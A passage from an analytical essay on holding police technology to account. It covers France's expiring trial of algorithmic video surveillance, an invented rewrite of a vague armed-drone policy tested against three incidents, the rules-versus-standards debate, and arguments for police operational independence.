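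In England, campaigners usually challenge a policy by judicial review, a claim that a public body acted unlawfully. They must apply promptly, and normally within three months. The usual remedy is a declaration or an order, not money. Both *Bridges* and the London case were judicial reviews. Judicial review can change the rules for a whole force, but each claim needs a willing claimant and a lot of money, and the force can replace its policy while the case is under way.

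Police object that lawsuits divert money and officers' time, and that a minimum award encourages claims over trivial mistakes. A notice period largely addresses these concerns. San Francisco's ordinance gives a department 30 days to correct an alleged violation before a person can sue, so the department can fix a missing signature without going to court. But the notice period also lets a department break the rule until somebody complains, which is a reason to exclude deliberate breaches.

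### Money and expiry

Councils can refuse to renew a contract, and higher levels of government can withhold grants. American federal law allows agencies to cut off money to a police department that discriminates by race, but only after a hearing, a formal finding, a report to Congress and a further 30-day wait. Officials rarely want to go that far, partly because the cut may hurt the residents the law protects. A clause that withholds only the money for the misused tool is a more credible threat.

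An authorisation with an expiry date ends without a complaint, finding or hearing. France set an expiry date for its trial of algorithmic video surveillance, which is software that detects events in camera footage. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed police and transport operators to test the software at large public gatherings until 31 March 2025. It could look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people in forbidden areas, dangerous crowding, fires and weapons. The law banned facial recognition and required an independent committee to evaluate the results.

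The committee's report, which became public in January 2025, found that the software's performance varied widely between operators and tasks. It was fairly good at spotting people in forbidden areas, less reliable at judging crowd density, and poor at detecting abandoned objects. On the national railway's cameras, it produced 270 abandoned-object alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff.

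In autumn 2024, before the findings were available, the head of the Paris police told members of parliament that the results were positive, and the government said it wanted to extend the method. Parliament then added a two-year extension to a transport security bill. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck out the extension because it had too little connection to the bill.

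The permission therefore lapsed because it had reached the date in the original law, not because of the software's poor results. The government soon tried again, with a clause in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics that would allow the trial to run until the end of 2027.

Operators had only a few months of real use during the Olympics, and software improves, so supporters could say that a longer trial was reasonable. That would justify another test of the tasks that had gone well, but it is a weak reason to renew permission for all eight tasks when one had produced 21 useful alerts out of 270.

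The sunset clause had some effect. It required those who wanted to keep the software to act, whereas San Francisco's rule for police trials lets officers keep a tool if the supervisors do nothing. It also forced a public evaluation, which Croydon's cameras never had. But the law set no minimum performance level for the software, so the government could read the evaluation and still ask for more time. A stricter clause would have specified in 2023 the measure and pass mark for each of the eight tasks, and barred parliament's committees from considering an extension until the evaluators had published their results.

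## A vague clause rewritten, and what precision costs

Pass marks and expiry dates are only two of the terms that a city can make precise in a police mandate. The following example is invented. An American city needs a policy on police drones, and its lawyers propose one sentence:

> The department may deploy drones, including drones fitted with less-lethal devices, where operationally necessary to protect public safety.

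Real policies can be just as open-ended. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), a model policy for police departments, lets trained staff deploy drones "when such use is appropriate in the performance of their official duties".

The city's clause has a purpose and a loose trigger, but no approver, test, log, outside check or penalty. "Deploy" covers both flying a drone and firing its weapon, which need very different justifications. "Less-lethal devices" could mean pepper spray, a Taser or a launcher for rubber bullets. "Operationally necessary" seems to mean necessary for whatever operation the police have chosen, so the officer who plans the operation also decides what it needs.

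### The new wording

A ban on armed drones would be simpler, and probably better for most cities. But suppose this council wants police to be able to stop a deadly attack with a drone, and that state law and the Federal Aviation Administration allow it. The council could replace the sentence with these terms:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Police may fly unarmed drones to the types of call on a published list, which includes reported weapons and violence in progress. They may use a drone fitted with pepper spray only to stop a person from killing or seriously injuring someone else. No police drone may carry any other device that can injure. |
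| Trigger | The operator may fire only if the person appears to have the present ability, opportunity and intent to kill or seriously injure someone else immediately, and no reasonable alternative, including waiting, would prevent it. The operator must give a warning first unless that would put someone at serious risk. No armed drone may fly within 50 metres of a gathering of 20 or more people. |
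| Approver | A deputy chief who is not commanding the incident must approve each armed flight before take-off, for one address and for two hours at most. Nobody may order the operator to fire. |
| Prior test | An independent laboratory must test each model and software version. The spray must hit the target area in 59 firings out of 59 at the longest permitted range. Every software update requires a new test. |
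| Log | The drone records video and sound throughout the flight. The log shows the operator, approver, flight path and time of each firing. By the end of the shift, the operator and the commander must each write down whom the person threatened, and which alternatives officers tried or rejected, and why. |
| Outside check | The city auditor reviews every armed flight within 30 days and publishes the findings. |
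| Consequence | If a flight lacked approval or a full recording, or the operator fired without meeting the trigger, all armed drones stay on the ground until the council votes to restore them. Anyone whom an unlawful firing injures may sue the city. The permission ends after two years unless the council renews it. |

Most of the trigger comes from the Policing Project's *An Act Regulating the Use of Force by Law Enforcement Officers* (2021), a draft state statute. It treats force as necessary only when officers have no reasonable alternative, such as keeping their distance, taking cover or calling in mental health professionals. An alternative can be reasonable "even if it extends the overall duration of the interaction", so a commander couldn't use force just to end a siege sooner.

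The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, takes a similar view. Its *Principles of the Law, Policing* (2017) would not let officers use force simply to finish faster, unless delay would endanger people or property or significantly interfere with other legitimate police aims. The last exception is fairly loose, so the city leaves it out.

The city is also stricter than the Policing Project's draft, which allows police to use ordinary force to make an arrest or protect property. The city requires a threat of death or serious injury before police can use even pepper spray from a drone.

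The draft lets a department issue a less-lethal weapon only to officers who have shown that they can use it properly. This tests only the officer, so the city adds a test of the machine. The number 59 is calculated in the same way as an audit sample, so a spray that missed 5% of the time would very probably fail the test. However, a laboratory test can't show whether pepper spray would stop a determined attacker.

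The city could base the consequences of a violation on the Policing Project's *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, a model law on approving police technology. If police use a tool beyond its approved scope, the act requires them to stop the activities outside that scope. This is a weak deterrent because police lose only what they never had permission to do, so the city grounds every armed drone instead. The act also calls for each use policy to address "whether and how" officials document their use of a tool. A policy stating that they needn't document it would apparently comply.

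The Policing Project's *Policing Technology Model Statutes and Legislative Resources* lists model laws on plate readers, data sharing and other technologies, but none specifically on armed drones. A city therefore has to combine rules on force with rules on technology. A city could also start from the model drone law in Bentley's *Policing the Police* (2018), which has a section limiting the technology a drone may carry.

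### Three incidents

In the first incident, a man with a rifle has locked himself in his flat. He is alone and hasn't fired, and police have evacuated the neighbours. In the second, 300 people are protesting and a few of them throw bottles at officers. In the third, a woman asks police to check on her father, who is alone in his kitchen holding a knife.

The original sentence would let police send an armed drone to all three and fire, because a commander could call each use operationally necessary. The sentence also doesn't require police to keep a record. If the department kept a flight log anyway, an auditor could use it to prove that the drone flew, but not that police were wrong to send it.

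The new terms give different results:

| Incident | What police may do | What record results | What an auditor could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed man behind a locked door | Look with an unarmed drone. Spray him only if he is about to shoot someone and nothing else would prevent it | Video, any approval, two written accounts | That nobody was within his reach or line of fire when the operator fired |
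| Protest with bottles | Watch the violence with an unarmed drone, but keep armed drones at least 50 metres away | Flight path and video | That an armed drone came too close, whatever its operator believed |
| Father with a knife | Look with an unarmed drone, but not spray him while he endangers only himself | The emergency call, video, two written accounts | That nobody else was in danger when the operator fired |

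Flying a drone into either home would normally also require a warrant or an emergency under the Fourth Amendment.

The man behind the door is the hardest case to judge. A rifle bullet can pass through a door, so police could argue that he was able to kill an officer in the corridor. Video might show where he pointed the rifle, but not what he intended. The auditor could still ask why the officers didn't move out of the corridor, because both accounts must include the reason for rejecting that option. San Francisco's 2022 clause on killing by robot did not require such a reason.

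The Policing Project's draft would allow more force at the protest than the city does. It lets police disperse a crowd with chemical agents if the chief or a designee has declared the assembly unlawful and decided that force is necessary. Officers must also give an audible order and time to obey it. An auditor might struggle to establish who heard the order, but could check a drone's distance from the crowd in the flight log. Chemicals sprayed from the air could also drift onto people who had thrown nothing.

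The father's case shows a real drawback of precision. Both the American Law Institute and the Policing Project would forbid deadly force against someone who endangers only himself, and the city extends this ban to pepper spray. If the father puts the knife to his own throat, the operator may not fire the spray, which might save him or might startle him into cutting himself. The council can't know which is more likely, but it should make the choice openly and in advance instead of leaving it to the operator.

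### A use that the new wording forbids

Suppose a man starts stabbing people at a crowded street festival. The nearest officers are four minutes away, but an armed drone is one minute away. The crowd rule forbids the flight, and the deputy chief isn't answering the phone. Most people would want the drone to go.

Washington State's legislature made a mistake of this kind in 2021. To keep military weapons away from police, it banned them from using firearms and ammunition of .50 calibre or greater. Many launchers for beanbags and other less-lethal rounds have a wider barrel, so police feared the ban covered these too. Another law passed that year required officers to use less-lethal alternatives, when possible, before deadly force. The legislature narrowed the ban to rifles in 2022.

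The city could add an emergency clause:

> If a person is shooting, stabbing or driving at other people, or is aiming a firearm at them, an operator may launch an armed drone without approval and use it near a gathering. All other terms still apply.

A looser version, such as "except in an emergency", could undermine the rule. At the next protest, a commander could point out that a bottle can fracture a skull, declare an emergency and send an armed drone in case things got worse. Before the following protest, the commander could launch one because the last protest had turned violent. Soon most armed flights would be emergency flights, and no deputy chief would have approved them. The Policing Project's APT Act has this weakness, because it requires a council's approval "absent an emergency situation" but doesn't define an emergency.

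The city's clause is narrower because it depends on an attack that a camera can record. It also waives only the approval and the crowd rule, so the operator still has to meet the rest of the trigger. Three further limits would help:

- The drone may take off only after the attack or the aiming has begun, so police can't station one above a march in advance.
- The auditor receives the recording within 24 hours and publishes the share of armed flights that relied on the clause.
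- If the auditor finds that a flight fell outside the clause, police can't use the clause again until the council votes to restore it.

Some wording in the rewritten clause could still be read too broadly. "Driving at other people" might describe an impatient motorist edging through a march, although spraying the motorist would still require a threat of death or serious injury. The clause also doesn't cover a man who seems to be wearing a bomb. The council could add explosives to the list, but somebody would eventually think of another case.

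### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a command a rule if its content is fixed in advance, as with a 50-metre limit. They call it a standard if a judge or other reviewer decides afterwards what it requires, as with "operationally necessary". American law on force relies heavily on standards. According to the Policing Project's *Use of Force*, most state statutes simply allow force whenever it is "reasonable".

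Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance what the law requires. Standards take more work to use, because each person who wants to act, and each judge who later reviews the act, must interpret the standard. People are also more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires.

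How often people will use the command therefore matters. If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once *n* × *s* exceeds *F*, where *n* is the number of uses. For example, a detailed rule that costs an extra $50,000 to write and saves $5 of work per decision would pay for itself after 10,000 uses. Plate searches would reach that number quickly, but armed drone flights in one city might never reach it.

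This is a reason not to write long rules for rare events, although the benefit each time a rule is used is much larger when a mistake could injure someone. It is also a reason to prefer a ban, which takes little work to write and apply. Cities can also share the work of writing longer rules. For example, the Stanford Center for Racial Justice reviewed the policies of the 100 largest American cities for its *Model Use of Force Policy*, so a small town doesn't have to repeat that review.

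In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. A rule can be simple, and a judge applying a standard can draw fine distinctions. A city that finds the new drone policy too complicated could therefore simplify it without going back to "operationally necessary".

Rules also become outdated. The city's policy names pepper spray, but in three years a company may sell a drone that drops a net. Because the policy forbids every device it doesn't name, police would have to ask the council before using the net. A list of forbidden devices would work much worse as new devices appeared, since police could use the net until someone added it to the list.

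Precise limits also encourage evasion at the edges. An operator could keep a drone 51 metres from a crowd, or a commander could count 19 people. An auditor enforcing the rule could not condemn either, though a judge applying a standard could. The auditor could at least report that armed drones kept stopping at 51 metres, and the council could then increase the minimum distance.

The officer must interpret an open-ended standard during the incident, and a court or review board interprets it again with hindsight. This can be unfair to officers too. An officer who sprays the father holding the knife might learn only years later whether it was "operationally necessary".

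Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, studied this problem in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) and *Police Discretion* (1975). He found that patrol officers in Chicago were in effect making policy about which laws to enforce, while their department maintained that it enforced them all. Davis accepted that officials need discretion but thought they had far more than they needed. He wanted police departments to limit it by writing and publishing their own rules. *Policing as Administration*, a later law review article, calls for public consultation on such rules, including those on roadblocks and data collection, as do Friedman and Ponomarenko. The article also calls for courts to check the rules for arbitrariness.

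Davis also suggested that an agency unable to state a general rule could publish its answers to hypothetical cases. The city could do this by attaching the three incidents to its policy. Officers under pressure would find these examples more useful to remember than a definition, and a reviewer could compare a real incident with them.

### The case for police operational independence

The best-known statement of operational independence comes from an English judge, Lord Denning, in *R v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, ex parte Blackburn* (1968). He held that no minister could tell the Commissioner where to keep watch or whom to prosecute, and that the Commissioner was "answerable to the law and to the law alone". American police chiefs have less protection, since a mayor can often dismiss them, but many of the same arguments apply.

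Police independence from politicians protects people whom politicians dislike. A mayor who controls police drones can use them against a rival's rally. Elected bodies can also write oppressive rules, as Hungary's parliament did against Pride marchers. A police chief with discretion can refuse to use a tool against peaceful marchers, but detailed orders from politicians may remove that choice.

Police also know things that councillors don't, and must act before they can consult one. The US Supreme Court allowed for this in *Graham v Connor*, and in *Scott v Harris* (2007) it refused to create a "magical on/off switch" that would impose rigid conditions on force. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, makes a similar objection to the American Law Institute's proposed limits on questioning during traffic stops. Under those limits, an officer who stops a speeding driver matching the rough description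 of a local robber might be unable to ask about the robberies.

Strict rules can also make officers withdraw. After Washington State restricted police use of force in 2021, some departments stopped attending certain mental health calls because they believed the law no longer let them use force on those calls. The legislature clarified the law the next year. In the meantime, some people in crisis may have gone without help, which an auditor checking for unlawful force would not have detected.

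Finally, independence makes it clear who is responsible, because a chief with full control of the operation has nobody else to blame. Under a council's rule, if someone dies because a drone stayed on the ground, the commander can blame the rule, and the council can blame the commander for not using the emergency clause.

These arguments are strong against political direction of a particular operation, but weaker against general rules that a council adopts in advance. Lord Denning's examples concerned individual decisions, and legislatures have always decided what powers police have. In 1999 the Patten Commission on policing in Northern Ireland preferred the term "operational responsibility", by which it meant that a chief constable should take operational decisions without direction but answer for them afterwards. The city's log and audit would fit that idea well.

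There is little evidence on whether strict rules endanger officers. The National Police Accountability Project (2022), an advocacy group, reports that officers in departments with more restrictive policies are less likely to be assaulted or killed. That comparison doesn't prove that the policies made officers safer, because the departments may differ in other ways.

Police organisations have also become more willing to accept detailed rules on force. In 2016 the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, rejected calls for departments to "unilaterally, and haphazardly" go beyond the constitutional standard of reasonableness. As the American Law Institute notes, the chiefs' association released a consensus policy in January 2017 with guidance on de-escalation, warnings and training. Washington State kept its stricter standard after clarifying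 the law. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* describes a duty to use the least force necessary to overcome resistance.

The drone policy unnecessarily takes some decisions away from the police. The rank of the approver and the two-hour limit are matters of staffing and tactics, so the chief could set them in a published order and change them after an operation goes badly. The council should keep control of the choice of weapon, the level of threat that justifies firing it, the crowd rule and the emergency clause.
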